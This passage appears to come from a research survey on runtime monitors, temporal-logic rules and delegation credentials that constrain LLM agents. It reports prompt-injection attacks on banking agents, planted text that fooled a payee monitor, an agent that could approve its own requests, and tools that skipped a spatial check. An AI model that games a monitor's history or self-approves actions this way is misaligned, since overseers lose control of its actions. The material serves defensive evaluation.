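The payee rule nearly halves the false alarms but misses somewhat more attacks. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the fall from 44.0% to 24.0% is a fall from 11 alarms to 6. In recordings from all the models, the payee rule removed 75 alarms from 700 harmless banking runs. It could not have added any, because every transfer it flags also breaks the general rule.

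The new rules help less when the other general rules stay in force. Replacing the old checks on transfers and emails with both new rules reduced the share of harmless runs flagged across all four kinds of task only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because many of those runs also broke another rule.

A programmer could write the payee check as ordinary code that remembers past payees, but in MFOTL the rule is one line with a precise meaning, and the same tested monitor can check it in any application.

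### When an attacker can write into the history

The payee rule depends on what counts as "known". In the first version, a payee was known if its account number had appeared earlier in the run in something that looked like account data. But the run's history also includes any text written by attackers that the agent reads. When the researchers planted text in the banking runs that the rule had flagged, the most effective kind made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of those runs. This weakness is in the monitor, so a more careful language model would not remove it.

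The fix was to accept a payee as known only if a lookup made by the agent itself had returned the account number. None of the planted texts worked after that. The stricter rule detected 403 of 576 successful attacks and flagged 6 of 25 harmless runs, the same as before. It would not help if the attacker controlled the system that answers the lookup.

The two versions give identical results on recordings without planted text. An evaluation therefore has to include attacks on the monitor's history to distinguish a sound rule from one that an attacker can easily defeat.

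Kekatos and colleagues also propose that a payee should count as known only if it predates the session, that an approval should name the exact payee and amount, and that a new payee should need explicit confirmation. They could not test these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary information.

### Missing approvals and timestamps

Explicit approvals appear in 6 of the 483 STAC chains, 2 of the 571 R-Judge records and none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs. None of the three benchmarks has real timestamps, so the researchers could test time limits only on logs they wrote themselves. Those tests show that MonPoly applies the limits correctly, but they don't measure how often agents break them.

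In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, which gives the task, and so cannot approve anything the agent proposes later. STAC's users send several messages, but a search of their messages found permission before the harmful step in only 3 chains.

For comparison, the researchers searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Sikaroudi used to test Concordat. Its policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing an order or a booking. Customers send about seven messages per run, and in 1,039 runs (52.5%) they gave permission before a change. Benchmarks can therefore record approvals if the user has a chance to give them. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well a monitor detects them.

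The researchers propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event:

| What the fields record | Fields |
|---|---|
| What happened, and when | timestamp, actor, tool, action |
| What the action affected | object, recipient, state before, state after |
| Where information came from, and whether to trust it | source, trust domain |
| Which approval and session apply | approval identifier, session identifier |

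For many path rules, a log without such fields fails Ferrando's test of whether a monitor receives enough information. Even the twelve fields may not be enough for a growing call graph, because none identifies the delegation an action belongs to.

### Temporal rules on live agents

Other researchers have tested rules on running agents. Maris, a 2025 system, calls MonPoly from inside a multi-agent application. According to Kekatos and colleagues, Maris's developers tested it with only 20 queries in each of three applications. Most of the larger tests use other rule languages.

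An early example is the rule language in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025). Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For example, before a bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. The conditions are ordinary Python functions, so a developer who wants a rule about earlier events has to program the check.

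With hand-written AgentSpec rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds, and an average run took about 10 to 25 seconds.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has "before" and "after" built into its language. One rule requires an agent to look up a customer's identity before reading an order, and the customer it finds must own that order. Agent-C handles each proposed call in three steps:

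1. It adds the call to the trace so far.
2. It asks an automated solver whether any continuation of this longer trace could still satisfy the rules.
3. If the answer is yes, the call can run. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again, up to a set limit.

A rule that a file must be closed *after* it is opened never blocks a call in this way, since the agent could always close the file later. Agent-C checks such rules when the agent tries to finish, and ends the run with an error if a required step is missing. The proof that Agent-C enforces its rules covers only runs that end without this error.

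*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a plan that the agent's model writes first, with branches for different tool results. A program verifier checks the plan against the rules before any tool runs. During the run, a monitor checks each call, and the agent can consult the plan if the monitor blocks one. A typical rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only if an earlier check on the same reservation confirmed that the passenger had not yet flown.

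Both teams used customer-service tasks from τ-bench or its successor:

| System, model and tasks | Runs without a violation (%) | Tasks completed without a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| Agent-C, GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 87.7 → 100 | 46.5 → 90.4 |
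| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 82.0 → 100 | 52.0 → 88.0 |
| Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 64.0 → 100 | 34.0 → 60.0 |

The first number in each cell is for an agent without enforcement. Here, blocking did not have to reduce task performance. He and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting, so the improvement with Soteria may be smaller for agents that reason for longer.

Enforcement matters more when the user wants something forbidden. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail tasks of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user wanted in 29.4% of them without Agent-C and in none with it.

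The perfect scores mean that no run broke the rules as the researchers had formalised them. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. The scores would not reflect a violation of a policy that nobody had formalised.

In a separate test of Soteria's parts, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks with verified plans but no monitor, and none with both. No test used the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in completed tasks comes from planning.

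Most of the overhead comes from extra work for the language model. With the open model Qwen3-32B, an average task took 333 seconds without enforcement, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds, so most of its extra time probably comes from the steps the agent adds after a refusal. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80, because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. On long tasks with a single request, it cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

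Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that agents under several other guards kept repeating the same blocked call. When MENTOR blocks a call, it therefore suggests a permitted next step. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is missing. MENTOR added negligible time, and interpreting free text with a language model cost at most 1.2 cents per task.

MENTOR's scores are not directly comparable with those of Agent-C and Soteria, because a task counts toward MENTOR's score only if all five attempts pass the benchmark's own compliance check. With GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR raised the score from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the retail score rose only from 23% to 26%. A language model translates the company's manual into MENTOR's rules and can introduce mistakes.

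These three systems were tested on single agents with a known set of tools. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a small test with handoffs between three agents, which answer weather questions, greet the user and say goodbye. One rule requires the greeting agent to call its greeting tool and then return control to the weather agent. Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke no rules. When a small Llama model ran two of the agents, some runs broke rules, and the monitor raised an alarm without blocking anything. All three agents were fixed in advance, so even in this test no new agents joined the call graph.

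### The example rule in MonPoly

For the rule about customer records, let *k* stand for a task and *r* for a record. If every email sent in a task after the read of *r* counts as derived from *r*, the company can write:

G ∀*k* ∀*r* ((send(*k*) ∧ P read(*k*, *r*)) → (¬withdraw(*k*, *r*) S approve(*k*, *r*)))

Here "send" means an email to an outside address. In the original trace, the intake agent reads *r* and the mail agent later tries to send the summary, with no approval in between. MonPoly reports a violation for that task and record. If a manager approves the release of *r* first, the rule holds until someone withdraws the approval.

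The manager can approve several records one after another without cancelling earlier approvals, which was difficult in Causal Past Logic. The formula names no agents, so the company needn't change it when the intake agent finds a summarising agent in a registry. But as in AgenticRV, every agent's events must carry the right task identifier.

To enforce the rule, the company would need a gate that sends MonPoly each proposed email as an event and waits for the result. A blocked attempt would not affect later ones, because MonPoly judges each event separately. In the replay study, MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second with at most 14 MB of memory, but it read complete logs from a file. The study did not measure the delay for a single email held at a gate.

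The company also has to ensure that "approve" events come only from the manager's approval system, never from text in a ticket or message, which an attacker could write.

The formula causes false refusals when a task involves several records. If the intake agent reads two records and the manager approves only one, MonPoly flags every outside email in the task, even one that uses only the approved record. To avoid this, the company's software would have to track which records each email uses, through every agent that handled the text.

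## A monitor for a network whose channels change during the run

MonPoly checks actions against rules about past events. An organisation may also want rules about where data could go next, because an agent that connects two systems can expose a record before anyone sends it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, describes a monitor that checks such rules whenever an agent changes the network.

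The monitor is for agents that help military staff with planning, for example by arranging the evacuation of casualties. All the tests took place in simulation.

### A graph of places and channels

The monitor maintains a location graph. Some of its nodes are computers and data stores, and each of these belongs to a release domain, a group of places with the same sharing rules. An edge between two of these nodes is a one-way data channel. Its weight is 0 if both ends are in the same domain and 1 otherwise, so the length of a path is the number of domain boundaries it crosses.

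The same graph contains physical places, such as landing zones, with distances in kilometres, so one search method can find both where an aircraft may land and where a record may travel.

The main rule for casualty records, which we can call the containment rule, has two parts. No copy of a record may be in a forbidden domain, and no path of open channels may lead from a copy to a forbidden domain. Suppose the network has four places:

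| Place | Domain | May hold the record |
|---|---|---|
| Records | medical | yes |
| Planning | medical | yes |
| Allied hospital | allied medical | yes |
| Contractor | partner | no |

The record is in Records, and two channels are open, Records → Planning and Allied hospital → Contractor.

1. At first, the record can reach only Planning, so the network obeys the rule.
2. The agent asks to open a channel from Planning to Allied hospital.
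3. This would complete the path Records → Planning → Allied hospital → Contractor, so the monitor reports a violation, although the record hasn't moved.

A check of the new channel alone would have allowed it, because both of its ends are permitted to hold the record. Direction also matters, since a channel from Contractor to Records would be harmless because it couldn't carry the record out.

Rules about what a system *could* do are usually hard to monitor, because a run shows only what the system did. The location graph stores which channels are open, so the monitor can check the rule against the current state. The graph also tracks every copy of a record. If a copy moves to Planning and the first channel then closes, the monitor still checks where that copy could go. It would not check an untracked copy.

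### Why one formula cannot cover networks of every size

A first-order formula can describe a path of a fixed length. With *E*(*x*, *y*) for an open channel from *x* to *y*, the following formula is true if a forbidden place is exactly two channels away from *x*:

∃*y* ∃*z* (*E*(*x*, *y*) ∧ *E*(*y*, *z*) ∧ forbidden(*z*))

Longer paths need longer formulas, as *FO and MSO Model Checking on Temporal Graphs* (2026) points out. A cleverer formula can't get around this. The reason is a theorem by Gaifman, which *Logical locality entails frugal distributed computation over graphs* (2009) uses to show that first-order logic cannot express whether a graph is connected. For the containment rule, the argument goes as follows:

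1. Take any fixed formula. By Gaifman's theorem, there is a distance *d* such that the formula depends only on what the graph looks like within *d* steps of its nodes.
2. Build two separate chains of channels, both of the same length and much longer than *d*. Put the record at the start of the first chain.
3. In network A, make the end of the first chain forbidden. In network B, make the end of the second chain forbidden instead.
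4. The two networks contain exactly the same neighbourhoods of radius *d*, so the formula has the same value in both.
5. The record can reach the forbidden place only in network A, so the formula is wrong for one of the networks.

*Invariance and Expressiveness* (2026) gives a shorter argument that allows infinite graphs. Suppose a first-order formula meant "a forbidden place is reachable", and consider the statements "not in one step", "not in two steps" and so on for every number of steps. The formula can be true together with any finite number of these statements, because the forbidden place can always be further away. By the compactness theorem, the formula could then be true together with all of them, which is impossible.

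Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues use this limit to show that no fixed formula in MonPoly's logic expresses the containment rule for graphs of every size. The logic's temporal operators don't help, because there is no past at the first event of a run, so a past-time formula reduces to an ordinary first-order formula about the current graph. The monitor VeriMon uses a fuller version of the logic that includes future operators. Zingg, Krstić and colleagues only conjecture the same limit for that version in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*.

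The result depends on a limit on the number of places. In a network of at most *N* places, a shortest path has at most *N* − 1 channels, so a formula that covers every length up to *N* − 1 is enough. For the four places above, that means up to three channels. The formula uses whichever channels are open at the time, so it stays correct as they open and close. But if someone adds a fifth place, it could miss a path of four channels.

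Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues accept that their theorem alone has little practical effect, because networks in their field are small. A company whose agents search an open registry may not know *N* in advance, but it could set a high limit and refuse to connect any places beyond it. A separate graph search is therefore more convenient than a very long formula, but not strictly necessary.

### Logics that can express reachability

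Adding recursion to a temporal logic removes the limit, because a rule can then define "reachable" in terms of itself. Gunadi and Tiu (2013), in *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic*, did this to stop Android apps from using other apps to get around their permissions. Their definition of a chain of calls is roughly:

trans(*x*, *y*) := call(*x*, *y*) ∨ ∃*z* (trans(*x*, *z*) held recently ∧ call(*z*, *y*))

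A rule can then forbid any chain from an unprivileged app to, for example, the internet. The monitor ran inside the phone's operating system and blocked calls that broke a rule. It took about 10 milliseconds to check an event against the rules about chains, compared with 1 millisecond for a rule about direct calls, and did not slow down as the history grew. The slowdown for the whole system was larger, with the average time rising from 169 to about 420 milliseconds in a test with a chain of ten apps already in memory.

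This speed depends partly on a fixed list of apps, because the program that generates the monitor expands each rule over every app on the list. If agents extend the network during the run, the monitor has to accept new names. DejaVu can accept them by using recursive rules, which Havelund and Peled added to its logic in *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification*. Zingg and colleagues added recursion to VeriMon and extended its computer-checked correctness proof.

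One of their test rules would suit agents well. It allows a process to send data only to the process that created it, or to an earlier one in the same chain of creation. When the creation events could arrive in any order, checking a whole trace took:

| Events in the trace | VeriMon (seconds) | DejaVu (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| 400 | 28.3 | 23.6 |
| 800 | over 120 | 83.4 |
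| 4,000 | over 120 | over 120 |

At 400 events, this averages 59 to 71 milliseconds per event on an ordinary laptop processor. The time per event grows because the monitor stores every connected pair, and the number of pairs grows with the trace. Zingg and colleagues expect better data structures to help a lot, but not to remove this growth. Their rule also never drops a connection, so if channels can close, the monitor would report paths that no longer exist.

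Other logics have operators for graphs that change over time. The containment rule uses the "reach" operator of one such logic, STREL. *A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nenzi, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes STREL for networks such as mobile sensors. Its algorithm, which needs a complete recording, evaluates "reach" without a distance limit by starting at the target places and working backwards along the links until the results stop changing.

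Two later papers monitor STREL properties during a run. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) presents a monitor that accepts updates in any order. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (Balakrishnan, Paul and colleagues, 2025) monitors simulated drones that must stay in contact with their flock. Nenzi and colleagues' definition of STREL allows links to change but fixes the list of locations, so an agent discovered during the run would need a location reserved for it from the start.

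According to *Towards Highly Scalable Runtime Models with History* (2020), Metric Temporal Graph Logic, a logic for changing graphs, is as expressive as MonPoly's logic, so it cannot express reachability either. It can still be fast to monitor. In *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020), a tool for this logic outperformed MonPoly on one rule when the tool deleted data it no longer needed.

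Another option is regular reachability, which concerns paths whose labels match a pattern. *First-Order Model Checking on Generalisations of Pushdown Graphs* (2012) adds it to first-order logic, but for model checking, which examines a model of a system rather than its events. VeriMon supports regular expressions, but they match the order of events in time rather than the channels along a path.

### Combining checks on place, time and content

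Some violations involve more than channels. In the main example of Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, an agent that plans medical evacuations takes four steps:

1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line.
3. It changes the cargo list. The cargo field still contains only the word "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

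Each step is allowed on its own, but together they misuse the medical marking. To detect this, the framework combines three monitors. The spatial monitor searches the location graph, and the temporal monitor checks the order and timing of events. The content monitor reads free text and runs first because it also identifies the records the other two must protect.

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts, from best to worst: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The combined verdict is the worst one returned by any of the three monitors. A "presumably" verdict means that the monitor relied on an uncertain method, in this case a search for words from a fixed list. By default, the system blocks only definite violations and refers presumed ones to a person. A precautionary setting blocks both.

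If the system only took the worst verdict, and the spatial monitor reported a violation whenever the aircraft crossed the front line, the system would also block lawful flights. To avoid this, the framework lets a monitor supply a condition that switches a rule on without counting as a violation. Here, the rule about the marking applies only once the aircraft has crossed the line. Adding such a condition can remove refusals but never create new ones. Each refusal comes with a record of the monitors that contributed to it.

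### Trying an action on a copy

The containment rule concerns the network as it would be after an action, so the system has to work out the effect before it allows the action. It handles each tool call as follows:

1. It applies the call's expected effect to a copy of the world state, which includes the location graph, the records' locations and the approvals.
2. The three monitors check the copy.
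3. If the combined verdict is acceptable, the system carries out the call. Otherwise it discards the change and tells the agent which checks led to the refusal.

In the four-place network, the forbidden path would exist only in the copy.

This requires an accurate prediction of what each tool does. Opening a channel has a predictable effect, but a request to an outside firm's agent may not. Simultaneous requests are another risk, as with AgenticRV's gates. If two agents each ask for one half of a forbidden path, and the system tries each request on a separate copy, both requests pass. The system therefore has to decide on one action at a time, as Ferrando's proof requires.

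### Results on attacks the researchers designed

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs for the evacuation agent, and the same number for an agent that plans military supply convoys. The results were identical for both agents:

| Checks in force | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | Harmless runs with a refusal (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Any one of the three monitors | 7 | 0 |
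| Spatial and temporal | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal and content | 4 | 0 |
| Spatial and content | 3 | 0 |
| All three, default setting | 1 | 0 |
| All three, precautionary setting | 0 | 0 |
| Rules for single calls, with no memory | 6 | 3 |

The agreement between the two agents is weak evidence about the success rates, because the researchers built each supply attack as a counterpart to an evacuation attack. But it does show that the design can be moved to a new field with little work, since the supply version needed only about 40 lines of new content.

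Removing the content monitor removes both its own checks and the information the other monitors need about which records to protect. When the researchers supplied that information separately, the spatial and temporal monitors missed three attacks instead of five. The remaining misses included a "sanitised" summary that still contained identifying details, which nobody could have labelled in advance because the agent wrote it during the run.

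Zero successes in nine attacks is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 30%. The researchers therefore generated 400 scenarios per domain by varying the open channels, the distances, the timing of approvals and other details. Together, the three monitors missed no attacks and refused no harmless runs, with an upper confidence limit of about 2% on each rate. The best pair missed 27.7% of the attacks.

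The generated scenarios also exposed a bug. At first, the system refused all 33 legitimate requests to open an approved channel, because two parts of the program identified the recipient of an approval in different ways. The handwritten attacks had missed this because the relevant attack contained no approval.

The researchers who wrote the rules also designed all these attacks, and they acknowledge that such a test overstates how well the system works. The 400 scenarios are variations on seven patterns they chose, so the low error rates may not extend to other kinds of attack. Rewording a text would also be enough to get it past the content monitor's word list.

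Excluding time spent on the language model and the network, checking an event took 5.2 microseconds on average, and 99% of checks took at most 13.3 microseconds. These times are far shorter than those for recursive formulas, but the tasks differ, because this monitor searches a small current graph from the places that hold a record, while VeriMon and DejaVu stored every connected pair that the trace had produced.

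### What blocking did to the agents' work

The next test used a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to choose the actions. In half of the episodes, the researchers planted a malicious instruction. There were 12 episodes for each combination:

| Planted instruction | Monitor | Episodes that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | off | 6 of 12 |
| Yes | on | 0 of 12 |
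| No | off | 1 of 12 |
| No | on | 0 of 12 |

The monitor refused an average of 2.4 calls in episodes with a planted instruction and 4.6 in episodes without one. Most refusals therefore occurred in episodes that were unlikely to end in a violation. The agent could try another route after a refusal, so the task did not necessarily fail. Twelve episodes with one small model are too few to estimate how the system would perform with current models.

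To measure more precisely how much blocking hinders the task, the researchers ran 400 episodes with a scripted planner that did not know the sharing rules and had to deliver a casualty's record as quickly as possible.

| Measure | Monitor off | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0% |
| Records delivered | 100% | 85.0% |

The monitor refused at least one call in 308 episodes. In 248 of these, the planner found another, permitted way to deliver the record. It gave up in the other 60, where no permitted destination was reachable, so blocking was correct. Refusals added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

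The recovery rate of 80.5% depends partly on the script. After a spatial refusal the planner tried another destination, and after a temporal refusal it asked for the missing approval. A language model might not interpret refusals so reliably.

### Rules are only as complete as the tools they cover

The researchers also looked for ways around the monitor and found two serious defects. First, three of the five tools that could put a record somewhere skipped the spatial check, so an agent could use one of them to reach a forbidden result even though the rule itself was correct. The researchers routed these three tools through the check and added a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden place with each of the five tools and checks that every attempt is refused.

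Second, the agent had access to the approval tools, so it could approve its own request. In the case tested, the spatial monitor still blocked the forbidden result after the agent satisfied the temporal rule this way. In the corrected system, each approval identifies its issuer, and the agent's own approvals don't count.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues conclude that complete enforcement depends on the set of tools, not the set of rules. They found both defects after finishing the other tests, then repeated all measurements on the corrected system. They do not claim to have found every gap.

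This conclusion matters even more when agents find new tools during a run. A coverage test is reliable only for the tools it includes, so each new tool needs a test before its first use, just as it needs a wrapper in AgenticRV. The fix for approvals also needs to be stricter with several agents. If any approval from someone else counts, one agent could ask another to approve its request, so only approval from a person with the authority to give it should count.

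### The example rule on a location graph

For the rule about customer record *r*, the company can treat its database, its agents and the outside world as places. A channel opens whenever one agent hands work to another. Under the cautious definition of "derived from *r*", every agent that has received text derived from *r* counts as holding a copy.

The containment rule would be too strict here, because it forbids a path to the outside even after a manager has approved the release. One of the framework's temporal rules fits better. It requires an earlier approval, for the same record and destination, before any action that brings the record closer to that destination. In the original trace, the channel from the mail agent to the outside is already open:

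| Step | New channel | Could *r* reach the outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent reads *r* | database → intake agent | no |
| Intake agent delegates the summary | intake agent → summarising agent | no |
| Summarising agent calls the mail agent | summarising agent → mail agent | yes |

If the manager has approved the release, the handoff can go ahead. Otherwise, the system refuses the third step, so the mail agent never receives the summary. This refusal comes one step earlier than in AgenticRV, but it also blocks a summary that the mail agent would have sent only to a colleague.

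The monitor should count a handoff as a channel only if an agent has made it or is requesting it. The company's agents may delegate to anything in the registry, so if every permitted handoff counted, *r* would be within reach of the outside from the start. The monitor should also check the email itself, because the manager may withdraw the approval after the mail agent has received the summary.

As with the MonPoly formula, the rule stays the same when the intake agent finds a new summarising agent, but a person or a program must assign the new agent to a domain. An agent that belongs to another firm, or whose origin is unknown, should count as outside.

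The graph tracks each record separately, so it can also avoid some of the false refusals that the MonPoly formula causes when a task involves several records. If two agents each read a different record and the manager approves only one, text from the approved record can still go out, as long as no agent that handled it has also received text from the other record.

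## Delegation credentials that limit how the graph can grow

The monitors described so far need events from the agents they cover, so someone has to wrap each new agent, pass on its task identifiers or assign it to a domain. An alternative is to limit a new agent's authority before it acts. If no agent can receive more authority than the agent that recruited it, many dangerous call graphs can't form, which leaves less to check afterwards.

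This approach relies on capability tokens, which are digitally signed records that allow the holder to take a specific action on a specific resource, usually for a limited time. An agent that delegates work passes on a token with the same limits or tighter ones. Researchers call this attenuation.

A2A has no built-in attenuation. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), the protocol doesn't show who started a chain of delegations or which agents are in it, and an agent in the middle can keep a forwarded credential and reuse it. Adding signatures is not enough to fix this. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) added signatures and protection against reuse to a simulated healthcare claim that passes between four parties. Their prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks, with a median processing time of 5.11 milliseconds. The remaining test exposed the lack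 of attenuation.

### Checking a chain from leaf to root

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system of the same name with two trusted parts. A policy engine issues tokens according to the company's rules, and a gateway in front of the tools checks the tokens. Each token names an agent, an action, a resource and a session, limits the number of calls, and sets an expiry time. A delegated token must keep its parent's action and resource. It can't allow more calls than its parent or expire later, and it must allow fewer further delegations.

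Suppose the intake agent receives a token for sending email outside the company and delegates it to the summarising agent, which delegates it to the mail agent:

| Holder | Signed by | Calls | Expires | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | policy engine | 3 | 10:30 | 2 |
| Summarising agent | intake agent | 2 | 10:20 | 1 |
| Mail agent | summarising agent | 1 | 10:15 | 0 |

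When the mail agent asks to send an email, the gateway works up the chain:

1. It checks the summarising agent's signature on the mail agent's token, compares the token's limits with those of its parent, and checks that nobody has revoked it.
2. It does the same for the summarising agent's token, which the intake agent signed.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the intake agent's token and that the policy engine signed it.
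4. It checks that the token in use has not expired and has a call left, that the mail agent is the one presenting it, and that the request matches its action and resource.

If the summarising agent had written "5 calls" into the mail agent's token, step 1 would fail. If the company revokes the intake agent's token at 10:10, both tokens below it stop working, because the gateway checks the whole chain every time. The mail agent can't delegate any further.

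Checking a chain with three levels took a median of 0.15 milliseconds. In small scripted tests, AGENTCAP refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. The larger tests used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a similar benchmark of hidden instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 |
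| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0 | 75.7 → 75.0 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 69.9 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0 | 73.0 → 69.9 |

The first number in each cell is for an agent without AGENTCAP. These benchmarks test single agents, so the improvement comes from the rules for issuing tokens, such as one that blocks a payment if the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text. The results provide little evidence about how well AGENTCAP handles delegation. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organisations for future work.

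### What attenuation guarantees

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, state the guarantee as a theorem. Let *C*₀ be the set of effects that the first token in a chain allows, and *C*ᵢ the set that the token after *i* delegations allows. Attenuation requires *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ at every delegation. The proof is by induction:

1. The first token allows exactly *C*₀.
2. If a token allows nothing outside *C*₀, a token derived from it allows nothing outside *C*₀ either, because its set is a subset.
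3. So no token in the chain, however long, allows an effect outside *C*₀.

The proof covers one delegation at a time, so it holds however the graph branches and whichever agents join it. A previously unknown agent has the same upper limit as any other.

The theorem assumes that every effect passes a checkpoint that can read the token's full limits. In practice, these limits can get lost between systems. Wei and Xiong describe how a policy such as "send this summary to Alice" can turn into a credential for sending mail, and then into a check that the credential is valid. They also cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools with no authentication at all.

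The recruited agent must also act only under the token it received. If the mail agent has its own standing permission to send email, an agent without that permission can get email sent by passing it text. In Costello's similar attack on ServiceNow, the sorting agent recruited a more powerful one. The attack would probably have failed if the sorting agent's token had covered only the ticket it was asked to read and the recruited agent could act only under that token.

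Attenuation alone cannot enforce limits on quantities. If an agent that may make one purchase gives each of two delegates a token for one purchase, neither token grants more than its parent, but together the delegates can make two purchases. Wei and Xiong address this with a shared ledger that reserves part of the task's budget before each purchase. Like AgenticRV's gates, the ledger must handle requests one at a time, so this part of the guarantee depends on shared, up-to-date information.

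Other tests suggest that the checks add little delay. Wei and Xiong report that cA2A, which adds attenuation to A2A, took about 0.22 milliseconds per delegation in a test on 5,400 generated chains. *AIP* (2026) describes tokens for MCP and A2A that added 2.35 milliseconds to a run with several agents, or 0.086% of the run's total time. AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, and each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token.

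### Permissions as a graph, and trouble in the chain

Instead of putting the limits in tokens, Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, store delegations as edges in a central graph. An agent may view a document if two conditions hold:

- a chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may view the document;
- the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to.

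A delegation can be conditional, for example valid for an hour or only inside the company's network. When the condition fails, the agent loses access at the next check, without anyone revoking a token. A depth-bounded delegation allows a fixed number of further handoffs. A group delegation takes effect only after enough people have approved it. A trusted component checks for these approvals before adding the edge to the graph.

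Ibrahim and Li prove that every agent's permission traces back to a person with the same permission. This guarantee is weaker than attenuation. Suppose Bob may view both engineering and personnel files, and his agent has a session only in engineering. If that agent delegates to a second agent with a session in personnel, the second agent can read files that the first can't. Whoever assigns the sessions has to prevent this.

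They tested the model on synthetic data resembling Google Drive and Slack, with up to 786,000 stored relationships. In the largest test, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, about 1.3 times as long as without agents. The mean was 2.2 times as high, so some checks were much slower. The two versions aren't fully comparable, because the one with agents also had to handle updates. The chains had at most two handoffs after the first agent, so the test gives little evidence about deep call graphs.

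*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses signed credentials, but gives each new sub-agent its own identity. Before creating a key for the child, a trusted component verifies the parent's credential chain and checks that the chain isn't too deep and that the child requests only permissions the parent has. The child's credential can't outlast its parent's, and revoking the parent's credential revokes every credential below it. When two existing agents work together, the session allows only what both may do, which would stop an agent with fewer permissions from using the other's. The paper describes the design but reports no measurements.

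A valid credential doesn't show that an agent is still behaving well. In Khan and Syed's *Agent-ZTA* (2026), the authority an agent can use at a given moment may therefore be smaller than the authority it was given. Suppose a user delegates to A, A to B, and B to C, and C may read and write:

- If a security tool reports a problem with A, the policy can stop C from writing but let it continue reading.
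- If C takes in malicious text, the policy can restrict the whole branch, including B's work that depends on C. B's other tasks continue.
- If a required report on A is missing or out of date, the system refuses the write.

Agent-ZTA relies on other software to detect the problem, and Khan and Syed report no experiments. Following the delegation chain would also miss problems that spread without delegation, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

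### Permitted actions that combine into a leak

Attenuation limits each action separately. Kaptein and colleagues treat access control as a policy that doesn't depend on the path, as is a token that grants a fixed permission. If an agent may both read confidential records and send email, such a token can't stop it from leaking a record.

Giving the two permissions to different agents doesn't prevent the leak. Suppose the intake agent delegates reading to one agent and emailing to another. Neither can leak the record alone, but the first agent can return the text to the intake agent, which can pass it to the second agent to email. Every token is valid throughout. Revoking the first agent's token after it replies doesn't help, because the intake agent already has the text.

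*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines attenuation with a history of the session. A gateway records the types of action taken and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential data and sending something outside. Muruaga proves that this prevents every forbidden outcome if each one requires a forbidden pair of actions and the gateway decides on one action at a time.

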